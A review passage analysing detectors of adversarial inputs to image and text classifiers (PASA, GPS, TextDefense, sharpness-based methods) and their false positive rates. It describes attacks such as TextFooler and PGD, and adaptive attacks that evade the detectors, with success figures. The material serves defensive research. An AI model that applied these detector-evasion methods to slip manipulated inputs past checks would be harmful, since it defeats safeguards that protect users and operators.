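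If attacked photographs are stable because they lie far from the training data, as Bhusal and colleagues propose, then legitimate images far from it should be stable too. A medical scan submitted to a classifier of animals and vehicles might therefore look attacked because its explanation hardly changes under noise. Bhusal and colleagues did not test such images, so this is a prediction from their account.

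### Later work on the direction of the signal

Three 2026 papers measure how outputs or internal features change under modified inputs, without using attributions. They suggest that the direction of the signal depends on more than the type of image.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, tested output change alone on chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 eight times and took the median change in output. Outputs changed less for clean images than for attacked ones, as on MNIST, even though these images are large and the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the method caught 94.8 percent of successful attacks and flagged 3.0 percent of clean images, averaged over three networks, three collections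 and four attacks. The attacks probably explain much of the difference from PASA's results. They either changed each pixel by at most about 0.01 or searched for the smallest change that would flip the label, and they stopped as soon as it flipped. The resulting images lie just past the decision boundary, so a little noise can move them back across it. The weakest attacks in PASA's tests allowed changes of 8/255, or about 0.03, and continued after the label flipped.

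The strength of the noise can determine whether attacked images seem more or less stable than clean ones. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to written descriptions. They measured how far CLIP's internal representation of an image moved under noise, on eight collections that include pets, cars, textures and satellite pictures. Under weak noise, attacked images moved slightly less than clean ones, but as the noise grew, they moved much more. Malik and colleagues interpret this to mean that an attack places the image in a small pocket of the representation space, and that only strong noise moves it out.

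This pattern is the reverse of PASA's, in which attacked images were less stable than clean ones under weak noise on MNIST and more stable under strong noise on photographs. Noise strength alone therefore cannot explain PASA's reversal. A detector's designer also cannot tell from the dataset whether attacked inputs will be more or less stable, since Malik and colleagues found both results on the same eight datasets.

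Testing for the wrong direction of change can reduce accuracy for ordinary users. An earlier defence for CLIP treated unusual stability under weak noise as a sign of attack and altered the images it flagged. Malik and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on clean images from 76.1 to 61.7 percent because it altered many of them. When they triggered the same defence by instability under strong noise instead, accuracy on clean images was 73.2 percent, and accuracy on attacked images was almost unchanged. Their trigger still flagged nearly 10 percent of the clean images.

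Malik and colleagues also found that the gap between clean and attacked images largely disappeared in versions of CLIP that had undergone adversarial training, which is training on attacked examples. There is a theoretical reason to expect something similar for explanations. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) proved that, for one-layer networks, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a suitable penalty for unstable Integrated Gradients attributions. Making a model more robust may therefore weaken the signal that an instability detector uses.

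The third paper, *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), tests whether attacks on classifiers that distinguish real pictures from generated ones can be detected from the shift in a classifier's probability after an edit such as a random crop. The best single classifier had an AUC of 0.761, and several were below 0.5 because the relationship between the shift and an attack was reversed. With the same random crop, the AUC was 0.757 for one classifier and 0.338 for another. A model trained on 24 measurements from several classifiers reached 0.981, but it needed attacked examples in training to learn the direction of the relationship in each case.

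### Is attribution change just output change?

PASA measures how much noise changes a model's output and how much it changes the attribution. Measuring both is worthwhile only if the attribution adds information to the output. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the two sensitivities are proportional, but if they were, both would rank all inputs in the same order and the attribution would be redundant.

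Their argument starts from a one-layer network, a weighted sum passed through a smooth curve, written $F(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$. For such a network, Chalasani and colleagues derived an exact formula for Integrated Gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x,u) = \big[F(x)-F(u)\big]\,\frac{(x-u)\odot w}{\langle x-u, w\rangle}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each feature receives a share of the total output change equal to its share of the change in the weighted sum. Bhusal and colleagues then treat the noise $\Delta = x'-x$ as a path of its own, with the original input as the baseline, and get

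$$\delta_2 \approx |F(x')-F(x)|\;\frac{\|\Delta\odot w\|_1}{|\langle \Delta,w\rangle|}$$

Since a model's weights are fixed, they conclude that $\delta_2$ is proportional to the output change. But the fraction also contains the noise, which differs for every copy, and the denominator can be zero.

With a baseline of zeros, the linear model $F(x) = 2x_1 - 2x_2$ has output 1 and attribution (2, −1) at the input (1, 0.5). Adding noise of (0.1, 0.1) leaves the output at 1, because the changes in the two terms cancel, but changes the attribution to (2.2, −1.2). The attribution changes by 0.4 in L1 while the output changes by 0, so the attribution change cannot be proportional to the output change.

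The general case follows from one substitution. The output change equals $\bar h\,\langle\Delta,w\rangle$, where $\bar h$ is the average slope of $H$ between the two weighted sums. Putting this into the formula for $\delta_2$ cancels the denominator:

$$|F(x')-F(x)| = |\bar h|\,\Big|\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\Big|, \qquad \delta_2 \approx |\bar h| \sum_i |w_i\Delta_i|$$

Both quantities contain the same average slope, but in the output change, positive and negative contributions cancel before the absolute value is taken, while in the attribution change every contribution counts in full. With independent noise on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image and weights of equal size, the attribution change is typically about 55 times (the square root of 3,072) the output change. It also varies by only about 1 percent from one noisy copy to the next, while the size of the output change varies by about 75 percent.

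This supports PASA better than proportionality does. With a single noisy copy, the attribution change is a much steadier estimate of the model's local slope than the output change, which can be near zero by chance. For any model, though, the attribution change is at least as large as the change in the score of the category it explains, because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness.

The approximation also drops a term. Treating the noise as its own path ignores the fact that noise alters the average slope all the way from the baseline. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive an upper limit for the one-layer case that includes this effect:

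$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x',u)-\mathrm{IG}(x,u)\| \le \Big(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Big)\|x'-x\|$$

Here $\sup$ means the largest value anywhere on the curve, $H'$ is the curve's slope and $H''$ its curvature. Even a model with a straight curve can therefore have a large attribution change if the slope is steep. For plain gradients, the limit contains only the curvature. PASA's attribution signal depends on both slope and curvature, so a large value doesn't by itself indicate the sharply curved boundary that the geometric argument for instability detectors relies on.

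The same paper also reports that explanations can change while logits barely do. It measures the change in an explanation relative to the change in logits, on 1,000 images per dataset, before and after adversarial training. For Integrated Gradients, this score rose from 7.26 to 9.19 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, from 4.25 to 4.48 on CIFAR-10, and from 5.56 to 5.60 on ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet. The effect is small on photographs, but it again contradicts a fixed ratio between changes in explanations and changes in logits.

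### What each signal contributes

Bhusal and colleagues also ran PASA with each signal alone. The table shows their published AUCs averaged over 13 attack settings: FGSM, PGD and BIM (an iterative version of FGSM) at four strengths each, plus C&W.

| Images and network | Output change alone | Attribution change alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
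| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

The attribution signal accounts for nearly all of PASA's detection performance on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and adds nothing on MNIST. On the other networks, combining the two signals works better than using either alone, by a wide margin on ImageNet. This pattern could not occur if the two signals were proportional to each other.

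The averages don't show a second reversal, which occurs between attacks on the same network. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, output change alone has an AUC of 0.96 against FGSM at a strength of 16/255, but 0.30 against PGD at the same strength and 0.08 against PGD at 64/255. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the signal is strong but points in the opposite direction from the one that works for FGSM. The attribution signal also reverses on the ImageNet ResNet, with an AUC of 0.93 against FGSM at 64/255 and 0.19 against PGD at that strength. So even the rule that benign photographs change more than attacked ones does not hold across all attacks and both signals.

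The ImageNet figures are also hard to reconcile with the stated alarm rules. Against PGD at 32/255 on the ResNet, output change alone has an AUC of 0.83 and attribution change alone 0.13, yet the full detector catches every attack at a nominal false positive rate of 1 percent. With those AUCs, output change alone could catch at most about 84 percent of attacks at that rate, and attribution change alone about 13 percent. A detector that flags an image when either test fails could then catch at most 97 percent. One that requires both to fail would have to flag at least 4 percent of benign images to catch every attack. The full detector may use the attribution change in the opposite direction, or it may combine the two numbers in some other way. Either would explain the gain, but a user who set thresholds from the paper's description might not reproduce it.

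### Attacks caught and false alarms

For their main results, Bhusal and colleagues compared PASA with U-LOO and three other detectors that need no attack examples to set their thresholds, using the same test design as in the U-LOO rerun. PASA had the highest average AUC on all five photograph networks, from 0.79 to 0.93. Its lead was only 0.01 on the CIFAR-10 VGG, where the next best detector, MagNet, which compares an image with a cleaned-up reconstruction, reached 0.79. On the two ImageNet networks, no other detector averaged above 0.48. On MNIST, MagNet did better than PASA, at 0.94 against 0.83.

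Some of PASA's high scores come from attacks that are easy to notice. At 64/255, an attack can change every pixel by a quarter of its full range. On CIFAR-100, PASA's AUC against BIM was 0.84 at that strength and 0.60 at 8/255. The results also differ between runs of what should be the same test. For PGD at 16/255 on the VGG, the full detector has an AUC of 0.82 in the main results and 0.61 in the experiment that tests its signals separately.

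The share of attacks caught at a low false positive rate depends heavily on the network. These are the results for the C&W attack.

| Images and network | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 2.1% | 3.4% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 82.2% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 6.8% | 20.2% | 42.1% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 34.5% | 67.9% | 85.3% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 45.6% | 67.3% | 76.2% |
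| ImageNet, ResNet | 75.2% | 87.3% | 94.1% |

At a false positive rate of 1 percent, PASA caught 82.2 percent of attacks on one CIFAR-10 network and 6.8 percent on the other, although both were tested with the same kind of images, noise spread and attack settings. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that deeper networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, learn more complex patterns and respond more to noise. On MNIST, at a false positive rate of 5 percent, PASA did worse than flagging images at random. They attribute its failure on MNIST to the small images, which give Integrated Gradients fewer features to score.

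The column headings give target false positive rates, set on the held-out benign sample, so Bhusal and colleagues also plotted the actual rates on the test images against them. PASA came closest to the targets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on changes in output probabilities under noise had the lowest rates, though PASA did better than U-LOO and MagNet.

Like the ML-LOO tests, this check covers only benign images that come from the same collection and that the network classified correctly. The CIFAR-100 network has a test accuracy of 64 percent, so requiring correct classification excluded more than a third of the ordinary test images. For the ImageNet networks, it excluded 24 and 30 percent. The excluded images are the hardest for each network, and unusual legitimate inputs probably resemble them more than they resemble the images that were kept.

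Results from Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska suggest how much such filtering matters. With a ResNet on chest X-rays, their method flagged 1.8 percent of clean images when they kept only the 429 that the network classified correctly with high confidence, and 3.0 percent when they used all 624. If the threshold was the same in both cases, the method flagged about 5.4 percent of the other 195 images, three times the rate for the 429.

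PASA is also weak against attacks that limit the total change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC against a PGD attack of this kind was 0.59, still the best of the five detectors. At the same nominal strength of 64/255, this kind of attack alters the image much less, with an average distance of 0.25 between the original and attacked images, compared with 8.5 for the version that limits each pixel. Bhusal and colleagues think Integrated Gradients may fail to register such small changes. They also say that PASA does not directly apply to attacks that paste a patch onto part of the image.

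Bhusal and colleagues also tested PASA outside images, on a small neural network that separates normal from malicious network traffic. PASA's AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99, compared with 0.63 to 0.76 for U-LOO. The attacks altered numerical features that summarise the traffic, and Bhusal and colleagues caution that real traffic might not be able to produce the altered values.

### Attackers who know about the detector

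The attacks so far targeted only the classifier. An adaptive attack also tries to make the altered input look normal to the detector. When Bhusal and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against PASA on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69, and every attacked image still fooled the classifier.

They reply that the attack is slow. An ordinary attack took 0.065 seconds per image, and the adaptive one took about 28 seconds, more than 400 times as long. They also argue that the attacker has two conflicting goals, to keep the image's wrong label and to make its attribution resemble the original's. This conflict may explain why the AUC stayed above 0.5. The extra time is a weaker defence. It would slow an attacker who wanted to alter millions of images, but 28 seconds is no obstacle to one who needs only a single altered scan or document to get through.

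In their later noise test, Malik and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the defence. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, who also use noise, assert that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against their method because the attack would have to survive random noise, but they did not test any such attacks. Other recent detectors have been tested against attackers who know about them. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers, includes attacks with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, and *GraphRectify* (2026) uses detector-aware attacks in its final evaluation.

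## The GPS test of masked words in text

PASA adds a little random noise to every value in an image. Text has no direct equivalent, because a word can't be changed by half a percent and noise added to a word's embedding usually produces numbers that match no real word. Detectors for text therefore tend to delete or mask whole words. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2026) uses an attribution to choose which words to mask, then measures how far the model's internal representation of the text moves when each one is masked. In its experiments, the representations of attacked texts moved about twice as far as those of benign ones.

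GPS measures instability in the representation, not in the explanation. It computes the attribution once, to pick which words to mask, and never compares it with the attribution of a masked copy. This makes it easier to judge whether explanations help to detect attacks, because a tester can replace the attribution with a random choice of words and see how much worse the detector gets.

### From ranked words to a verdict

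GPS protects transformer classifiers, neural networks that turn each token into a list of numbers and revise that list, layer by layer, in the light of the other tokens. It first computes an embedding of the whole text $T$, which is the average of the lists in the last layer:

$$\mathbf{e}(T) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\mathbf{h}_i^{(L)}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i^{(L)}$ is the list for token $i$ in the last layer $L$, and $\Omega$ contains every token except the special markers that the model adds.

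GPS then ranks the words. The best-performing version uses gradients. Let $\ell(T)$ be the cross-entropy loss for the category that the model chose, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to its own answer. The importance of word $k$ is

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j\in S_k}\big\|\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j}\ell(T)\big\|_2$$

where $S_k$ is the set of tokens that make up the word and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the input embedding of token $j$. A word scores highly if a small change to its embedding would strongly affect the model's confidence. Because the score is a sum, a word that splits into more tokens tends to score higher for that reason alone.

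For each of the 20 highest-ranked words, GPS makes a copy of the text in which a mask token replaces that one word. It computes the copy's embedding $\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k$ and the cosine distance from the original:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{e}(T)\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k}{\|\mathbf{e}(T)\|_2\,\|\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_k\|_2}$$

The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Tuck and Verma illustrate it with the sentence "The film was severely awful", in which an attacker replaces "awful" with "terrible". Masking "film" or "severely" in the attacked sentence gives a shift of 0.010 or 0.012, respectively. Masking "terrible" gives 0.028, compared with 0.014 for masking "awful" in the original.

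The last step is a BiLSTM, a small recurrent network that reads a sequence in both directions. Its input is a trace that lists the shift and importance score of each word in the original order, with zeros for words outside the top 20. The network learns from labelled examples to classify these traces as benign or adversarial. With 20 masked words, GPS runs the classifier 21 times and computes one gradient for each text. Tuck and Verma found that masking only five words kept 98 percent of the performance they got with 50.

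### Attacked texts shift twice as far

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDB film reviews, Yelp business reviews and AG News articles, which the classifiers sort into four topics. They attacked two classifiers, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with three methods. TextFooler replaces important words with synonyms, BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context, and DeepWordBug edits characters, as in "moive" for "movie". For each of the 18 combinations of dataset, classifier and attack, they trained the detector on 5,000 texts, half of them adversarial, and tested it on another 1,000.

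The mean shift, measured as cosine distance, was 0.014 for benign texts and 0.028 for adversarial ones. The gap is less striking as an angle, about 10 degrees versus 14. Adversarial texts shifted more than benign ones in 88.9 percent of the experiments, but not in the rest. The recurrent network trains on attacked examples, so it can learn which kind of text shifts more in each setting. PASA can't, because its thresholds come from benign examples alone.

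Tuck and Verma conclude from these results that the altered words are unusually sensitive to masking. The means do not show this directly, because they include masked words that were not altered. When Tuck and Verma masked 20 random words instead, the ratio of adversarial to benign shifts was still 1.88, compared with 1.93 for words chosen by gradient. Twenty random words may include most of the altered words in a short news item, but they are much less likely to in a long film review. If the ratio is similar for long reviews, an attack makes the representation of the whole text less stable, including the parts the attacker did not change.

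### How much the explanation adds

Tuck and Verma also tried two ways of ranking words by attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. Attention rollout follows these weights through the layers, and Grad-SAM multiplies them by their gradients. The accuracy in the table is the average of the figures Tuck and Verma published for the 18 settings.

| Choice of the 20 words | Mean shift, benign | Mean shift, adversarial | Average ratio | Detection accuracy |
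|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.93 | 88.5% |
| Grad-SAM | 0.014 | 0.027 | 1.84 | 84.6% |
| Attention rollout | 0.014 | 0.028 | 1.91 | 79.1% |
| Random | 0.013 | 0.026 | 1.88 | 77.5% |

Detection accuracy does not rise with the size of the shift. Grad-SAM has the lowest ratio but the second-highest accuracy, while attention rollout has nearly the highest ratio and is only slightly more accurate than random selection. Average instability is about the same for all four methods, so the 11-point advantage of gradients over random selection must come from something else in the trace.

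One possible explanation is that the gradient is better at finding the altered words. If it ranks them near the top, the trace may contain a few sharp peaks in the right places, which an average would hide. The other is that the importance scores themselves help the network. The random control can't separate these effects because it picks words at random and also gives each an importance of 1, so the network no longer sees any real scores. Testing random words with their true gradient scores, and gradient-chosen words with every score set to 1, would separate them, but the published comparisons include neither control.

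The importance scores may help detect attacks on their own, because their size depends on the model's confidence. For a classifier with two categories, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the model's internal score multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen category. The factor is 0.45 in size when $p$ is 0.55 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. An attack that stops as soon as the label flips tends to leave the model unsure, so every word in the attacked text may get a large score. To that extent, the scores may measure the model's confidence more than they explain its decision. A benign review that leaves the model equally unsure would then look suspicious too. A detector that used only the model's confidence would be a useful comparison, but Tuck and Verma did not include one.

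An earlier detector, *TextShield* (Lingfeng Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), shows that attribution scores can reveal attacks without any masking. It computes four gradient-based attributions for each text, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, feeds each one to its own recurrent network, and combines the four outputs. Each test used an attack that it had not been trained on. The detector's F1 was between 89.9 and 97.5 percent against four word-swapping attacks on a BERT classifier, about 85 percent against an attack that swaps characters for lookalikes, and between 77 and 81 percent against attacks on whole sentences. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that really are attacks) and recall (the true positive rate).

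Tuck and Verma rebuilt TextShield because its code was not available, and their version averaged 84.2 percent accuracy over their 18 settings. TextShield, which uses attribution scores without masking, did better than masking random words (77.5 percent). GPS, which uses both attribution scores and masking, did better than either. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two detectors use different networks and TextShield uses four sets of scores.

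GPS did not improve when Tuck and Verma (2025), in the extended version of the paper, replaced the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients, a more principled attribution method. On AG News, with RoBERTa as the classifier and TextFooler as the attack, accuracy rose from 79.8 percent with 10 integration steps to 82.3 percent with 100, still below the 88.7 percent that plain gradients reached. An attribution method's usefulness in this detector evidently depends on something other than how well it reveals a model's reasons.

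### Word swaps and character edits

If the explanation helps by locating the altered words, methods that rank those words higher should detect attacks better. Tuck and Verma tested this with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which is higher when the altered words are nearer the top of the ranking. In its usual form, an altered word at position $i$ adds $1/\log_2(i+1)$ to the total, which is then divided by the best possible total. If an attacker changed one word, the ranking scores 1 when that word comes first and 0.5 when it comes third.

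Across the 24 combinations of dataset, classifier and ranking method tested for each attack, Spearman's rank correlation between NDCG and detection accuracy was 0.655 for BERT-Attack and 0.517 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug, which edits characters, it was −0.103, not significantly different from zero. The correlation also varied by dataset. It was 0.903 for AG News and 0.723 for Yelp, but only 0.255 for IMDB, which was also not significant.

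The positive correlations support the idea that ranking the altered words more accurately helps against word swaps, but less strongly than they appear to. The 24 points include the random control, which ranks the altered words poorly and lacks real importance scores, so part of the correlation may reflect the difference between gradient-based and random rankings.

The choice of words to mask made little difference in detecting character edits in film reviews. On IMDB, masking random words gave 93.6 percent detection accuracy with RoBERTa and 92.9 percent with DeBERTa, while choosing words by gradient gave 95.8 and 96.8 percent. DeepWordBug, which makes these edits, seems to disturb long reviews so widely that almost any sample of words reveals it.

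The difference between the two kinds of attack also appears when a detector is tested on an attack it was not trained on. A detector trained on TextFooler had an F1 of 0.839 on BERT-Attack and 0.915 on DeepWordBug. One trained on DeepWordBug scored 0.875 on TextFooler but only 0.649 on BERT-Attack. Flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.667 on a test set with equal numbers of benign and adversarial texts.

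Tuck and Verma attribute this failure to DeepWordBug being the weaker attack, since transfer from weaker to stronger attacks is limited. The lack of a correlation for DeepWordBug suggests that the network may instead have learned cues peculiar to misspellings, which fluent replacements don't produce. Either way, a user who trains GPS on misspellings can't count on it to catch well-chosen synonyms.

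Changing the dataset or the classifier hurt the detector less. Its F1 was 0.878 when trained on Yelp reviews and tested on IMDB reviews, and 0.855 in the reverse direction. Moving from RoBERTa to DeBERTa gave 0.827, and the reverse gave 0.880. But both datasets are ordinary English reviews and the two classifiers are similar, so this is a mild test for a detector that might encounter dialect or pasted source code.

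### How many benign texts GPS flags

Tuck and Verma report accuracy and F1 for their main detector, but not false positive rates. If half the test texts are benign, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks add up to twice the error rate. At the average accuracy of 88.5 percent, they would add up to 23 percentage points, and if they were equal, GPS would flag about 11.5 percent of benign texts. For BERT-Attack on IMDB with DeBERTa, where accuracy was 75.5 percent, the two rates would add up to 49 points.

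The appendix to the extended version has enough detail to go further for the Integrated Gradients variant. With precision $P$ and recall $R$ on a balanced test set, the false positive rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{R\,(1-P)}{P}$$

With 25 integration steps, recall was 81.7 percent and precision 80.9 percent, which implies that the detector flagged about 19 percent of benign news items. With 100 steps, it caught 92 percent of attacks and flagged about 27 percent of benign items. The extra steps improved the overall score partly by making the detector flag more inputs. The plain-gradient version is more accurate in this setting, and its false positive rate is at most 23 percent, though the exact rate is unknown.

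The choice of adversarial texts also makes the test easier. Tuck and Verma kept only attacks that fooled the classifier, which is common practice and makes sense for measuring protection against wrong answers. But as a result, every adversarial text in the test has crossed a decision boundary, while most benign texts presumably have not. The test leaves out altered texts that the classifier still gets right. A customer's message with several typing errors that is still classified correctly has much in common with those texts, so the test gives little evidence of how GPS would treat it.

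### A detector that searches for steep ground

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, measure instability without an attribution. They take the model's chosen category $y^*$ as correct and look for the small change to the text's embeddings that most increases the loss:

$$\max_{\|x-x_0\|_F\le\epsilon}\ell(x,y^*)$$

Here $x_0$ holds the embeddings of the original text and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. A large increase means that the text sits in a narrow dip, where a small change is enough to undermine the model's answer. The search is a PGD attack, and its results are comparable between texts only if it gets equally close to the maximum each time. Zheng and colleagues therefore adjust the step size until every search reaches the same level of convergence. Without this adjustment, the AUC on the short film reviews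 in SST-2 fell from 0.954 to 0.811.

They give two reasons why attacked texts should be in such dips. Training lowers the loss on ordinary texts, which tends to move them away from decision boundaries, but the model never trains on the attacked ones. Attackers on text, like those on images, also tend to stop just past the boundary. The argument is about distance from the boundary, so it applies equally to a benign text that is close to one.

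Unlike Tuck and Verma, Zheng and colleagues report the share of benign texts their detector flags at a fixed detection rate. The table shows this false positive rate when the detector catches 95 percent of attacks on BERT. PWWS is another attack that replaces words with synonyms.

| Texts | PWWS | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 32% | 30% | 16% |
| IMDB, film reviews | 20% | 14% | 15% |
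| AG News, news items | 5% | 4% | 4% |

The AUCs behind these figures are all above 0.91. For SST-2 and TextFooler, the AUC is 0.928, and the detector flags three in ten benign reviews. The detector did worse against a stricter version of TextFooler that keeps the meaning and grammar closer to the original; on AG News, its AUC fell from 0.988 to 0.728.

Tuck and Verma also ran this detector and TextShield on their own data. These are the average accuracies over the six combinations of dataset and classifier.

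| Attack | GPS, gradient | TextShield | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 83% | 81% | 85% |
| TextFooler | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| DeepWordBug | 93% | 85% | 85% |

GPS has a clear lead only on character edits. For BERT-Attack, the sharpness detector did better on average, and GPS reached 85 percent in only one of the six settings. Differences of a few points between detectors may reflect how each team ran them. For BERT-Attack on RoBERTa, Zheng and colleagues reported 94.1 percent accuracy on AG News and 81.3 percent on IMDB, while Tuck and Verma reported 83.7 and 87.3 percent with the same method.

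Sharpness also needs a threshold, and the right one varies between datasets. In Tuck and Verma's tests, a threshold that gave an F1 of 0.913 on Yelp reviews gave 0.755 on IMDB reviews. *GradID* (2025) describes deciding what counts as high or low sharpness as an unsolved problem, and proposes estimating it from the intrinsic dimensionality of gradients, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.

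### The spread of word importance

*TextDefense* (Lujia Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea behind ML-LOO to text, so it too measures dispersion rather than instability. It computes a leave-one-out score for each word and flags a text if the scores are too dispersed. Shen and colleagues reason that an attacker replaces the few words that matter with rare or misspelled ones that the model can't use, so the prediction comes to depend on many irrelevant words. In a typical benign text, a few words have high scores, or none does because several words repeat the same evidence.

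They summarise the scores $s_i$ with a quantity that they call entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i |s_i|\log|s_i|$$

The scores don't add up to 1, so $H$ is not entropy in the usual sense. When the scores are small, $H$ grows with their size as well as their spread. As written, the sum would also grow with the length of the text, but the detector seems to use the average over words, since its thresholds are only about 0.04 to 0.07.

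This measure can wrongly flag short benign texts. In the four-word review from the opening section, each word has a score of about 0.25, because there is little other evidence, and the average of $-|s_i|\log|s_i|$ is 0.34. TextDefense would flag the review, though nobody has altered it. The published results are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. On Amazon reviews, which average 88 words, a threshold of 0.06 caught 96 percent of attacks and flagged 12 percent of benign texts. On Twitter messages, which average 16 words, a slightly higher threshold caught 68 to 91 percent of attacks, depending on the method, and flagged 14 to 20 percent of benign messages. Lujia Shen and colleagues attribute the weaker results to attacks that replace abusive words with harmless ones, which changes the correct label.

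The interquartile range, the measure that ML-LOO uses, did almost as well as entropy, with average AUCs of 0.972 and 0.975. These are far higher than the same statistic got in the rerun on colour photographs, although that rerun used Integrated Gradients and much stronger attacks. When Lujia Shen and colleagues replaced leave-one-out scores with gradient scores, the AUC of the entropy measure fell to between 0.12 and 0.26. They take this to mean that gradients don't capture a word's real importance. But AUCs this low mean that the signal is reversed, possibly because $-|s|\log|s|$ is negative for scores above 1. Leave-one-out scores can't exceed 1, but gradients can, so larger gradients in attacked texts would lower the measure.

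TextDefense has the same weakness as the simple version of ML-LOO. Lujia Shen and colleagues made attackers continue after the label flipped, until the model gave the true label a probability below a target. TextDefense's average AUC was still above 0.90 at a target of 0.20, but only 0.645 at 0.02. But making the attacks confident reduced TextFooler's success rate from 93 to 76 percent of texts and raised the share of words it changed from 13 to 23 percent. A grammar classifier accepted only 22 percent of the resulting texts. Tuck and Verma did not vary the confidence of their attacks, so it isn't known whether GPS would fail in the same way.

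Lujia Shen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about TextDefense and had to get past it while changing no more than 20 percent of the words. Without the detector, TextFooler succeeded on 83 percent of texts. Its success rate fell to 37 percent with a threshold that flagged 9 percent of benign texts, and to 11 percent with one that flagged 17 percent.

### Where GPS can work

GPS needs access to the classifier's gradients and last layer. Tuck and Verma suggest that gradients from a substitute model could rank the words when the classifier is closed, but GPS would still need a way to get the embedding shifts. Unlike PASA, GPS also needs labelled attacks for training, and its poor transfer from DeepWordBug to BERT-Attack shows how much the choice of training attacks can matter. Tuck and Verma did not test attackers who know about the detector.

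Their two classifiers have 125 million and 184 million parameters, which is small for a language model, and each sorts short English texts into two or four categories. Both models have a mask token. RoBERTa was originally trained on text with masked words, so masking a word produces input similar to its training data. The version of DeBERTa in these tests was trained to detect replaced tokens instead, so masked text may be less similar to what it was trained on. Models that generate text, including those behind chatbots, usually have no mask token. To screen prompts for one of them, a detector would have to delete the word or replace it with something else, and that choice would partly determine the size of the resulting shift.

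## How much explanations vary when no attack is present

An explanation can change even when nobody has tampered with the input. A detector can identify an attack only if the attack changes the explanation by clearly more than this background variation, called the noise floor. The noise floor is high in some common set-ups. For example, two runs of SHAP on the same loan application, with the same model, can return top-three feature lists with no features in common.

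### Why one input gets several explanations

LIME and SHAP both query the model on copies of the input with some features removed. Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos, in *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, trace the randomness in the methods' scores to the choice of data that replace the removed features and to the shortcuts used to reduce computation.

SHAP needs stand-in data because most models can't run with a value missing. When it removes an applicant's payment history, it fills the gap with the payment histories of other people, called the background data, and averages the model's outputs:

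$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that SHAP keeps, $K$ is the number of background rows, and $z^{(k)}$ is one of those rows. The average changes with the sample of rows. If the model's outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 across the rows, an average over 100 rows has a standard error of 0.03. A SHAP score is a difference between such averages, so part of the error cancels, but the remaining error can still change the ranking of features with close scores.

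As a shortcut, Kernel SHAP samples feature subsets at random and LIME does the same with masked copies of the input, so their scores can vary between runs. Leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline have no random step, so they give the same scores every time. ML-LOO and TextDefense therefore avoid this source of variation, but PASA doesn't, because it adds random noise to a copy of the input.

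Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured the baseline variation in LIME's explanations of text by changing only the number of masked copies. They explained the decisions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) with 1,000 to 7,000 copies per text, and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies, LIME's default. The average similarity was 82.0 and 84.0 percent on two collections and 71.5 percent on IMDB film reviews. They link the lower figure to length, since longer texts generally need more copies. On IMDB, with fewer than 4,000 copies, even a slight change in that number produced a very different explanation.

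Burger and colleagues say that an earlier study by Sinha and colleagues, which used only 500 copies, greatly overestimated LIME's instability. Their own test changes both the number of copies and which copies are drawn, so it doesn't show how much two runs at the default setting would differ. They don't determine what causes the instability.

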